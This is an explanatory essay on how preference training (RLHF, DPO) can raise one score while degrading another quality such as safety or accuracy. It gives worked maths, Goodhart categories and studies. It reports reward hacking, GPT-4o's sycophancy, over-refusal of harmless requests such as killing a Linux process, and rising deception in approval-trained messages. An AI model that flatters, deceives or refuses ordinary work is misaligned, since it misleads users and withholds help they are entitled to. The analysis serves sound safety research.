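# How maximising one preference score can degrade another quality, and whether constraints prevent it

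## Preference training and the qualities its score leaves out

Preference training is a late stage in making a language model, a program that answers prompts by predicting text. By this stage the model can already write fluently and follow instructions. Developers ask people, or another AI model, to choose between pairs of answers, then adjust the model to produce the preferred sort of answer more often. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) credits RLHF with the success of ChatGPT's release.

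Developers ask people to choose between answers because such choices take little effort. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, points out that comparing two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one, and that qualities such as tone or harmlessness have no single correct answer to imitate. However, a choice does not record why the person preferred one answer.

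Suppose someone tells an assistant they have had a headache for two days and asks what to do. A confident answer would be: "That's a tension headache. Take ibuprofen, drink some water, and it will be gone tomorrow." A careful answer would be: "It's probably a tension headache, and ibuprofen usually helps. See a doctor if it came on suddenly or you have a fever, because I can't tell the cause from here." A rater who chooses the confident answer may like its brevity, warmth or certainty, but only the choice is recorded. Real data have the same ambiguity. In a pair of answers that Liu and colleagues take from the PRISM dataset, the question is who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", and the other named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change. The rater preferred the longer answer, but may have done so because of the name or the caveat.

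### From pairs of answers to a score

To get from clicks to a number that training can raise, developers fit a reward model. This is usually a language model with a new output layer that gives a single score to any prompt and answer. The fit rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

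Suppose the confident headache answer scores 2 and the careful one scores 1. Their exponentials are 7.39 and 2.72, so the formula predicts that raters choose the confident answer 73% of the time. Adding 100 to both scores does not change the 73%, because only the difference matters. Such a score therefore has no natural zero, and no particular value means "good enough".

Fitting adjusts the scores to make the observed choices as probable as possible. The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the answer the rater chose. In this example, the loss is 0.31 if the rater chose the confident answer and 1.31 if they chose the careful one.

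The 73% could come from raters who all lean mildly towards the confident answer, or from a group in which 73 in a hundred always choose it and the other 27, all nurses, never do. The standard model assumes that all raters share one underlying preference, which Liu and colleagues count among its main weaknesses. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, add that real choices can be circular (A over B, B over C, C over A) when different attributes decide different comparisons, and no single score can reproduce that pattern. Fitting the model produces scores anyway, and whatever the nurses knew about sudden headaches only makes the gap between the two answers' scores somewhat smaller.

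### Raising the score near the reference model

Training then adjusts the language model to earn a high score without moving far from the reference model, the model as it stood before preference training. Write p(y | x) for the trained model's probability of answer y to prompt x, and ref(y | x) for the reference model's. The usual objective is to maximise

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(p ‖ ref)

The KL divergence is the average of log(p(y | x) / ref(y | x)) over the trained model's answers. It is zero when the two models behave identically, and it grows fast when the trained model favours answers that the reference model would rarely give. The constant β sets how strongly this divergence is penalised. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only on answers like those it was fitted to, and without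 a penalty the trained model can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations still use the penalty in 2026.

The objective has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. Dividing by −β turns the problem into minimising the average of log(p / ref) − r/β. Up to a term that does not depend on p, that quantity is itself a KL divergence, between p and the distribution proportional to ref × exp(r/β). A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions coincide. So

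p(y | x) = ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever total makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose the reference model gives the confident headache answer 25% of the time and the careful one 75%. Training raises the confident answer's share to 48% with β = 1, 71% with β = 0.5 and 98% with β = 0.2. Raters prefer the confident answer 73% of the time in all three cases, so a weak enough penalty can turn a mild majority preference into near-uniform behaviour.

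Only two things enter the formula, the score and the reference model's habits. Answers with equal scores keep the relative odds they had before training. The penalty, for its part, is indifferent to content: it charges for dropping a needless apology in just the way it charges for dropping a warning about fever. (Real training only approximates the formula, by sampling answers, scoring them and adjusting the model in small steps.)

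Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, aims at the same solution without fitting a separate reward model. It works backwards from the formula. If the trained model is the solution for some score, that score must equal β × log(p / ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two answers to one prompt are compared, so the Bradley–Terry formula can use the language model's own probabilities, and training fits those directly to the pairs. In the headache example, with β = 0.5, the confident answer went from 25% to 71% and the careful one from 75% to 29%. Multiplying the difference between the two log-ratios by β gives 1, the original gap in scores. The equivalence holds only for the finished solution. Raheja and Pochhi note that nothing in DPO enforces the KL limit during training, which they think explains why it overfits more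 easily. Lambert reports that DPO often lowers the probability of both answers in a pair, the rejected one more, and that some researchers suspect the freed probability goes to answers nobody rated.

### Goodhart's law, reward hacking and over-optimisation

Writers often merge the terms "over-optimisation" and "reward hacking", though the differences between them are worth keeping. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), for example, lists over-optimisation among the synonyms or closely related terms for reward hacking.

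Goodhart's law applies to measures in general. The economist Charles Goodhart, whom Lambert quotes, wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For example, a kind tone may well go along with good medical advice as long as nobody rewards the tone itself.

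Reward hacking means raising the proxy score (the measured stand-in) in ways that do not serve the true quality behind it, or that harm it. For example, the assistant is reward hacking if it learns to open its headache answer with three sentences of sympathy because sympathy scores well, while the advice stays the same, even if nobody is much worse off.

Over-optimisation is a pattern across a whole training run in which the true quality improves with the score, peaks, and then falls as the score keeps climbing. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) treats it as a special case of reward hacking. Not all reward hacking is over-optimisation, since a run can gain some points through padding while its advice still gets better on balance. Lambert also separates over-optimisation from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of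 the same task. An over-optimised model scores better on new examples too, but the score doesn't quite measure the true quality.

Definitions of reward hacking differ on how far true quality must fall. Suppose doctors rate the assistant's headache advice at 60 out of 100 before training, 75 halfway through and 68 at the end, while its preference score rises throughout. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022) call a proxy unhackable only if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward, so the drop from 75 to 68 is enough to show that this proxy is hackable. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) says hacking occurs when the trained model ends up with less true reward than the model it started from. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this second definition as the less strict of the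 two. Under it, the example involves no hacking, because 68 is still above 60. A developer who checks only that the trained model beats the starting one would pass it and miss the seven-point drop.

Skalse and colleagues also proved that unhackability is a very strong condition. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) summarises the result. If the model may be any stochastic policy, meaning any rule that gives answers with some probability, a proxy that varies at all is unhackable only when it ranks every policy as the true reward does. Over a finite set of policies, useful unhackable proxies do exist. The theorem shows that training can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. Whether a given run does so has to be tested by experiment, which is hard because nobody can look up an answer's true reward. Experiments usually use a substitute.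 Aouad and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human raters, fitted much smaller ones to its choices, and treated the large model's score as the true reward.

### Where a second quality can stand

"True quality" has so far meant a single thing, but the headache answer has several qualities. It can be useful, safe (it does not lead a person with meningitis to stay at home) and well calibrated (its confidence matches the evidence). Suppose usefulness is the primary objective, the score that training maximises, and the confident answer still scores 2 and the careful one 1. Developers can then treat safety or calibration in one of three ways.

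A single preference score can combine safety with usefulness. Suppose a confident answer that omits a warning earns 2 points for usefulness and none for safety, while a careful answer that includes it earns 1 point for each. If each safety point counts w times, the confident answer totals 2 and the careful one 1 + w, so the careful answer wins only if w is above 1. Raters who weigh both qualities before choosing an answer apply some such weight without stating it. Whatever w is, a large enough gain in usefulness outweighs the missing warning.

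Another option is a constraint, which requires a measured quantity to stay below a cap, or above a floor, while training maximises something else. Here the quantity could be the output of a cost model, which is a reward model for harm. Suppose the confident answer has a cost of 1, the careful answer has a cost of 0, and the average cost is capped at 0.2. If every prompt were like this one, the trained model could give the confident answer at most one time in five, however high its usefulness score. Without the cap, at β = 0.5, the share was 71%. Once the average cost is below the cap, the constraint gives no reward for reducing it further. In practice, an adjustable weight enforces the cap. *IR³* (2026), which proposes a ceiling on the part of a reward that its method attributes to hacking, compares this weight to a thermostat because it rises while the measured amount is over the ceiling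 and falls once the amount is back under.

In the remaining case, the quality appears in no score and no constraint. Calibration might be such a quality. If raters don't care whether the assistant writes "probably" or "certainly", the two wordings score the same and the trained model keeps the reference model's habit. But if raters pick "certainly" 55% of the time, it scores 0.2 points higher on the Bradley–Terry scale. At β = 0.1, that difference multiplies the odds of "certainly" by more than seven, even though nobody decided that the assistant should sound more certain.

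### Three failures under one name

If the assistant's headache advice is worse after training than before, the decline may have more than one cause. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, says that "reward hacking" covers distinct mechanisms, including exploiting a learned reward and under-investing in unmeasured qualities, and warns against pooling them into one rate.

The primary score may no longer measure the quality it stands for. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The language model trained against it apologised persistently, and the training run collapsed. Wang and colleagues name an authoritative tone and formatting as other features that can raise scores in this way. A headache answer that opens with an apology and uses bold headings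 could outscore both of the earlier answers while being less useful than either.

A second quality may have fallen as a side effect even if the primary score is accurate. For most people with a two-day headache, the confident answer may well be more useful, since it gives a plan in two lines. Usefulness and its score then both rise, but the answer omits the warning about fever and states a guess as fact. A more accurate usefulness score would not prevent this, because it was never meant to measure the qualities that were lost.

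Training can also push the measure of the second quality too far. If developers add a cost model to penalise harm, the assistant might start answering questions about headaches with "I can't give medical advice. Please consult a professional." Measured harm would be close to zero, but people with ordinary headaches would learn nothing and those with dangerous ones would no longer be warned about sudden onset, so the assistant may actually be less safe. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a related pattern in models that work with both images and text, which exploited an asymmetry in their reward by refusing harmless or ambiguous inputs. In an older, text-only case, a 2023 chat model declined to explain how to kill a Linux process on the ground that it is wrong to harm "any living being". Lambert, who reprints the exchange, cautions against blaming the training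 method alone, because the developers' data guidelines and the deployment settings also shaped such refusals.

Which of these failures a real incident illustrates can depend on what the developers meant the score to measure. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o extremely sycophantic. When a user claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, the model called this "incredibly powerful". Lambert observes that preference data can reinforce such behaviour when they give too much weight to being supportive and too little to being accurate. If the score was meant to measure the overall quality of an answer, it had stopped doing so, and the developers needed a better reward model. If they meant it to measure how much people like an answer, it may have worked perfectly well, and accuracy was a second quality that fell and needed its own measure.

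## Why a second quality falls as the score rises

Raising the score can lower a second quality, such as GPT-4o's accuracy, depending on how the two are correlated across the model's current answers. The exponential solution gives an exact rule for this dependence.

Let η = 1/β be the strength of optimisation, so that a weaker KL penalty means a larger η. For a single prompt, the solution is

p(y) = ref(y) × exp(η r(y)) / Z(η)

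Now take any second quality, such as safety, and let s(y) be its value for answer y. Its average over the trained model's answers is a ratio of two sums:

S(η) = Σ ref(y) exp(η r(y)) s(y) / Σ ref(y) exp(η r(y))

Differentiating with respect to η multiplies every term in both sums by r(y). The quotient rule then leaves

dS/dη = average of (r × s) − (average of r) × (average of s) = Cov(r, s)

where the averages run over the answers of the model trained at strength η. The covariance is positive if answers with above-average scores tend to be safer than average, and negative if they tend to be less safe. A little more optimisation raises safety in proportion to a positive covariance and lowers it in proportion to a negative one. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove this as a lemma and apply it to agreement with users' mistakes. The proof puts almost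 no conditions on s, so the rule also covers qualities that nobody has thought of measuring.

If s is the score itself, the covariance becomes the variance of the score, which is never negative, so the expected score can't fall as η grows. The KL divergence from the reference model can't fall either, because its rate of change is η times that same variance (*Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching*, 2026). This is a good reason to call η a strength, but its value means little without the scale of the scores. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that multiplying every score by a constant has the same effect as dividing β by that constant, so two reward models that rank all answers identically can still produce different trained models.

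With many prompts, the rule applies to each prompt separately, and the overall change is the average. The correlation across the whole test set can therefore be misleading. For example, a model's answers may be both useful and safe on easy questions and neither on hard ones, so the two qualities correlate positively across the test set. If the more useful answers to each question are the less safe ones, training for usefulness would still lower safety on every question.

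### A three-answer example

Suppose a user wants to get rid of a two-day headache and the model has only three possible answers. A is a general statement that headaches have many causes. B is the careful answer, recommending ibuprofen with a warning about fever. C is an hour-by-hour plan for fast relief, with double the recommended dose and no mention of a doctor. The reference model gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.499 and 0.001. Their preference scores are 0, 1 and 3, and their safety values are 0, 1 and −5.

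| η | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Expected score | Expected safety | Cov(r, s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 49.9% | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 26.6% | 72.3% | 1.1% | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 10.9% | 80.3% | 8.8% | 1.07 | 0.36 | −0.90 |
| 3 | 2.7% | 53.8% | 43.5% | 1.84 | −1.64 | −2.97 |

The row for η = 2 comes from multiplying each reference probability by exp(2r). A stays at 0.5, B becomes 0.499 × 7.389 = 3.687, and C becomes 0.001 × 403.4 = 0.403. Dividing each by their sum, 4.591, gives probabilities of 0.109, 0.803 and 0.088. The expected score is then 0.803 × 1 + 0.088 × 3 = 1.07, and the expected safety is 0.803 × 1 − 0.088 × 5 = 0.36.

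Safety peaks at about η = 1.13 and is back below the reference model's level by about η = 1.83. A developer who trained at η = 1 and tested the result would find that the score had risen from 0.50 to 0.75 and safety from 0.49 to 0.67. They would probably conclude that making the model more useful also makes it safer, and that more of the same training would help. Even the covariance is still slightly positive at η = 1. The test might also miss the dangerous answer, C, which makes up only 1.1% of the model's answers at η = 1. About a third of tests with a hundred answers would include no C, and those would put safety at around 0.73.

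Each answer's contribution to the covariance is its probability, times the distance of its score from the average, times the distance of its safety from the average. In the reference model, A contributes +0.12 because it is below average on both, and B contributes +0.13 because it is above average on both. C is far more extreme than either, but it contributes only −0.01 because its probability is one in a thousand. Each unit of η multiplies C's odds relative to B by e², or about 7.4. By η = 2, C's contribution is −0.91, which far outweighs the others. B's contribution is no longer positive by then, because the average score has passed 1 and B now scores below it. Further optimisation replaces B with C.

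In principle, a developer could forecast all of this from the reference model's answers alone. Shapira and colleagues show that the total change in s at any η equals the reference model's covariance between s and exp(ηr), divided by Z. In practice, the forecast depends on very rare answers because the exponential gives them so much weight. At η = 3, C has a weight of 8,103 and B has a weight of 20. A developer who drew 500 answers from the reference model would have a 61% chance of seeing no C. They would then forecast a safety of 0.95 at η = 3 instead of −1.64.

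A strong initial correlation, such as the 0.88 between score and safety in the reference model here, therefore gives little assurance that safety will keep rising with the score. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) examined nine combinations of a reinforcement-learning environment and a flawed reward, and found reward hacking even though the flawed and true rewards were strongly positively correlated in most cases. In four of the nine, the flawed reward rose sharply and the true reward dropped once the model reached a threshold of capability. These experiments mostly varied model size rather than η, so they support the warning about extrapolation more than the covariance rule.

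*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) comes closer to the example. It tests a method that steers a language model towards high reward while it writes, varying the steering strength, 1/β, from 0.5 to 2. At 0.5 there was no sign of hacking. At higher strengths the average reward kept rising, but the share of answers that GPT-4 judged at least as good as a comparison answer fell below 40%. Clipping the reward at 2 per token prevented this. Clipping also works on the three answers. If C's score can't exceed 1, its odds against B never change, and safety at η = 3 is 0.94. However, clipping would also ignore any real merit above the cap.

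Shapira and colleagues tested whether the sign of the score gap between agreeing and factual answers predicts whether sycophancy rises or falls. For each question in which a user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a reply, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that stuck to the facts, then scored both groups with public reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. They then used a different model and best-of-N selection, which draws N answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. A larger N made the selected answers more sycophantic on prompts where agreement scored higher, and less sycophantic where correction did. This tests selection among finished answers rather than training, though a model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than its starting point.

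A second quality can fall without rising first. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) show that as optimisation increases, the true quality can improve steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or decline immediately. Shapira and colleagues give an example in which quality falls and then rises. Answers that agree with a user's mistake all score 1, most corrections score 0, and a few corrections score much higher. Mild optimisation favours agreement, so accuracy drops, but strong optimisation finds the high-scoring corrections, so accuracy recovers.

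### Conflict, omission and error

The covariance determines whether safety falls, but it doesn't explain why C scores 3. That score has at least three possible explanations, and a remedy for one can be useless for another.

The goals may really conflict. Perhaps the double dose does bring most people faster relief, a few end up with a bleeding stomach, and no gentler plan works as quickly. The score of 3 is then a correct measurement of usefulness, and more data or a better reward model would only confirm it. Training can still stop the fall in safety by maximising r + ws instead. B is then worth 1 + w and C is worth 3 − 5w, so B wins whenever w is above a third. With w = 0.5 and η = 3, the model gives B 98.9% of the time, which raises expected safety from −1.64 to 0.99 but lowers expected usefulness from 1.84 to 0.99. Somebody has to choose the weight by judging how much relief to give up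 for how much safety, because no amount of preference data can settle that alone.

*Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) shows that lowering η slows the drift but can't guarantee its direction without some information about the harm, so it can't replace choosing that weight.

Alternatively, the score may omit safety. Suppose C is useful because of its hour-by-hour detail, not its dose. Then there could be an answer D, with the same plan, a normal dose and a warning, that also scores 3 but has a safety of 1. D would be safer than C without scoring lower. But because their scores are equal, if C was ten times as common as D in the reference model, it stays ten times as common at every η.

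More ratings of usefulness won't break this tie, because C and D are equally useful. Lamparth and colleagues show more generally that many different reward functions fit the same preference data, whatever the sample size, so a feature that matters can look just like one that doesn't. Measuring safety and including it in the score fixes the omission, but someone has to think of safety first. Any positive weight on safety is enough to favour D over C. With w = 0.5 and η = 3, the odds of D against C rise by a factor of e⁹, or about 8,100, with no loss of usefulness.

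The third possibility is an error in the score. The reward model may have seen hardly any answers like C and learned from ordinary ones that detail raises the score. Suppose raters who compared B with C would choose B 88% of the time. On the Bradley–Terry scale, that puts C two points below B, at −1. With this corrected score, safety at η = 3 would be 0.95. More data can help here if it includes C. A thousand pairs of answers from the reference model would include C about twice, while a thousand pairs from the model trained at η = 2 would include it about 176 times, so it makes sense to collect new choices on the trained model's answers. Lamparth and colleagues describe the same gap in evaluation, where a test on a fixed set of answers can miss how a reward model affects the answers that optimisation produces.

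A better reward model can help with this kind of error too. In the experiments of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, larger reward models and more comparisons both reduced the harm. But those experiments treated the labels as correct by construction, and the paper lists the mismatch between labels and what people want as a separate source of over-optimisation that it does not model. If raters like C because they don't know the dose is dangerous, collecting more of their choices will only confirm the 3, and choices from pharmacists would help more.

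Shapira and colleagues found a similar pattern with sycophancy. Three public reward models, with about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, scored agreeing answers above correcting ones on a similar fraction of prompts, which the researchers attribute to the preference data. This evidence is suggestive at best, since the models differ in more than size. The agreeing and correcting answers also came from different instructions, so some of the gap in scores may reflect an encouraging style rather than agreement itself.

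*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) groups omitted requirements and wrongly assessed ones under "proxy error". That is reasonable for explaining how optimisation exploits a score, but a developer choosing a remedy needs to separate them. One way is to have better-informed raters reassess C's usefulness. If they rate it lower, the score was wrong. If they don't, but somebody can write D, the score omitted something. If nobody can write D after a serious attempt, the conflict is probably real.

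### Where the Goodhart taxonomy fits

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways (regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial) in which optimising a measure can break its relationship with a goal. Their models have one goal and one measure, so the taxonomy does not cover a conflict between two accurately measured goals. It directly covers error in the score, and it covers omission if the goal is usefulness and safety together but the score measures only usefulness. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* discusses such omissions under the extremal type and mentions a 2020 theorem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that omitting attributes can, under certain conditions, lead to unlimited loss.

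In regressional Goodhart, the score equals the quality it is meant to measure plus random noise. Picking answers with high scores favours those whose noise raised their score, so they turn out worse than their scores suggest. If quality and noise are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, each extra point of score is on average half quality and half noise. Quality therefore keeps rising with the score, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* concludes that regressional Goodhart alone can't explain a decline.

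The covariance rule gives the same result. Write the score as r = q + z, where q is true quality and z is noise independent of it in the reference model. Since exp(ηr) = exp(ηq) × exp(ηz), q and z remain independent after training, and Cov(r, q) equals the variance of q, which is never negative. This requires the averages of exp(ηq) and exp(ηz) to be finite, as they are for any bounded score. Quality can therefore fall only if the score's errors are related to quality, as when the score overrates bad answers in particular.

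*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls regressional Goodhart the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because Bayesian reasoning can allow for the expected noise. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* questions whether the original law was about this form at all. That objection seems right here, because regressional Goodhart explains why a result turns out less good than its score suggested, but not why a second quality falls.

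The three answers illustrate extremal Goodhart. Safety equals the score for A and B, so a straight line through them predicts a safety of 3 for C, but the real figure is −5. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two versions of this problem. The measure may rest on a simplified relationship that was accurate enough for ordinary cases, or the relationship itself may change in extreme ones. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives a hypothetical example in which a reward model is trained only on data where longer answers are better, so it keeps rewarding length after extra length stops helping. According to the paper, extremal Goodhart is probably the main reason true quality fell in its experiments.

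How bad this gets depends on the size of the rare errors. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that which form occurs depends on the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure. Long tails, where enormous errors are rare but not negligible, make harm more likely. A developer can learn very little about that tail from the average error rate on ordinary answers.

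Causal Goodhart arises when someone acts on the measure, or on something connected with it, in a way that breaks its link to the goal. For example, informative answers tend to be long, but making an answer longer doesn't make it informative. Wahi reports a production case in which a revised prompt raised a model judge's pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by using the judge's preferred vocabulary. The system's precision at finding defects didn't change. Additional data could help if they include comparisons that separate length from information, such as long, empty answers against short, informative ones. More examples in which the two rise together wouldn't help the reward model distinguish them.

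Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is the supposed colonial bounty on dead cobras, which led people to breed them. In preference training, the counterpart would be a model that deliberately manipulates its score. The three-answer example doesn't require deliberate manipulation. C becomes common because the formula multiplies its probability, and Wahi notes that an optimiser can exploit an evaluator's weakness without representing it. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* judged its own models too weak for adversarial strategies and warned that its fitted curves might break down for stronger ones. For stronger models, new preference data might also be a less reliable fix, because a model that knew how its answers were scored could adapt to the corrected score too.

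## Measured cases of a second quality falling

Researchers have reported that harmlessness, helpfulness and factual accuracy can each fall when a model is trained for something else. A clean test would involve training a model on one preference score, measuring the second quality before and after without relying on a related reward model, and repeating the training on neutral data as a control. None of the cases below does all of this. Few of the researchers tried to separate conflict, omission and error as causes, so the cause usually has to be inferred from the study's design.

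### Helpfulness and harmlessness

The starkest numbers appear in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* by Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026). They took Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with seven billion parameters, and trained it separately for helpfulness, humour and harmlessness. Public reward models for the three qualities scored its answers to 2,000 test prompts. The average scores, after normalisation, were:

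| Trained for | Helpful | Humorous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.76 | −0.42 | −0.23 |
| Humour only | −0.81 | 0.53 | −0.40 |
| Harmlessness only | −0.79 | −0.92 | 0.42 |

Each run scored well on the reward it was trained on and badly on the other two. However, the table doesn't include Zephyr's scores before this training, so it doesn't show whether any score fell, or by how much.

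The researchers also tried six methods that used all three rewards together, and five of them scored above zero on every reward. The best of these for helpfulness, the paper's own constrained method, scored 0.39 on helpfulness, 0.22 on humour and 0.17 on harmlessness. A fairly helpful model can therefore score well above −0.23 on harmlessness, which suggests that much of the shortfall came from leaving the harmlessness reward out of training. Helpfulness and harmlessness may also conflict to some extent, since none of the six methods came near 0.76 on helpfulness, but those methods may just have optimised helpfulness less strongly.

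All of these scores came from reward models, not people. Any answers that exploited a flaw in the helpfulness model would still count as helpful, so the 0.76 may also include some error. The researchers give error margins for their experiments with two rewards but not for this one.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic asked crowdworkers to chat with a model and choose between two replies at each turn. On the helpfulness task, workers chose the more helpful and honest reply. On the harmlessness task, they tried to provoke bad behaviour, such as help with planning a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful reply, which the researchers then treated as the worse of the two.

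A reward model trained mainly on choices about one quality, helpfulness or harmlessness, did much worse than chance at predicting choices about the other. Helpfulness scores must therefore have tended to be higher for the replies that workers on the harmlessness task had marked as harmful. On such prompts, the covariance between helpfulness score and safety is negative, so training for helpfulness should make a model less safe. As predicted, workers found it far easier to get harmful replies from models trained only for helpfulness than from models trained for both qualities.

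No reply can fully help the bank robber and also be harmless. But the workers were looking for such prompts, which presumably make up a small share of what people ask an assistant. The models trained on both sets of choices were very helpful and much less harmful, so at least some of the harm could be avoided without making the models much less helpful. Larger reward models also judged both kinds of choice more accurately, and their accuracy depended less on the exact mix of training data.

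The same project also had the opposite failure, over-refusal. Many of its earlier models gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues came to believe they had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness. During training, the model's harmlessness scores had risen to the top end of the range found in the harmlessness data, while its helpfulness scores were still ordinary. A model can easily learn to reply "I can't answer that", which probably earns close to the best score for harmlessness.

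The researchers' method of collecting data made this worse. Workers picked the more harmful reply at every turn, so conversations deteriorated as they went on, and the data contained little guidance on what a good reply to a harmful request would look like. A reward model could learn from this data that a flat refusal beats a dangerous answer, but much less about whether a refusal that explains the danger beats a flat one. The researchers wanted refusals that explained the danger, and nicknamed a model that could write them a "hostage negotiator".

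This looks like omission, since a better reply existed but the harmlessness score barely distinguished it from a refusal. Training on more helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem, which fits that explanation. But the researchers offer the explanation as their belief about some earlier models and didn't test it in a controlled experiment.

The Linux refusal of 2023 and the more recent image-and-text models mentioned earlier both show over-refusal. A test of only harmful requests can't detect this fault, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score.

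### Approval and accuracy

Clicks from users cost much less than crowdworkers' judgements, and they played a part in the GPT-4o sycophancy episode of April 2025. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the company trains its chat models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial individually, together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

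Suppose, for example, that the primary signal scores a reply that corrects the user 1 point above a reply that agrees, while the thumbs signal scores the agreeing reply 2 points higher. If the thumbs signal has 20% of the weight, the correction leads by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 points. At 40%, the agreeing reply leads by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points. The change in weight reverses the ranking even though neither signal has become less accurate and nobody has decided that the model should flatter people.

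None of the tests that OpenAI ran before releasing the update tracked sycophancy. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, though some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI relied on the positive signals from users, finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later. It has since said that it will treat problems of this kind as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials look good.

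The favourable user trial is consistent with omission, because approval can rise while a quality it doesn't measure falls. But the score may also have contained an error. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published earlier the same week, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would make the ratings a poor measure even of user satisfaction. OpenAI called its fuller explanation an "early assessment" and gave no measurements of sycophancy before or after the update, so there is no way to tell how much each change contributed.

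*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) reports measurements from a simulation of training for approval. The researchers had two open models of about eight billion parameters, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news. GPT-4o mini played an audience of 20 different people and chose between two messages at a time. The researchers then fine-tuned each writing model on the messages that most of the audience preferred. In a second version, the models also learned to predict the simulated people's reasons. Both versions used supervised fine-tuning without a separate reward model, but the audience's choices still determined what the models learned.

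Approval mostly rose. Against the untrained model, an equally popular one would win half the comparisons, and the trained models won up to 7.5 percentage points more than that. Real people took part in one test, where they preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons. GPT-4o then checked all the models' messages for several kinds of harm. For the second version of the training, the shares of messages it flagged were:

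| Harm | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Populism in campaign statements | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour on social media | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

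Nine of the ten rates rose, even though the models had explicit instructions to stay truthful. In one example, the trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, a detail not in the product description.

Most of the increases are small, though. Each test set had 1,024 items, so if each model wrote one message per item, Qwen's misleading pitches rose from about 9 to about 13. By a rough calculation that treats the messages as independent, only the increase in Qwen's social media disinformation, from about 17 posts to about 49, is clearly too large to be due to chance. The consistent direction of the changes is some evidence of a real effect, but the ten rates are not independent, because they come from only six combinations of model and task.

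The paper's abstract also makes the trade-off look stronger than it was. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but those figures come from different training versions. In the version that gained 6.3 points, misrepresentation rose from 2.28% of pitches to 2.41%. The abstract's election figures combine results from different models.

The most likely cause is that the simulated audience saw only the messages, so it couldn't check them against the product description or the news article. Llama's social media posts became more popular while disinformation fell, which suggests that approval and accuracy need not conflict. However, the fall in disinformation was only borderline statistically significant.

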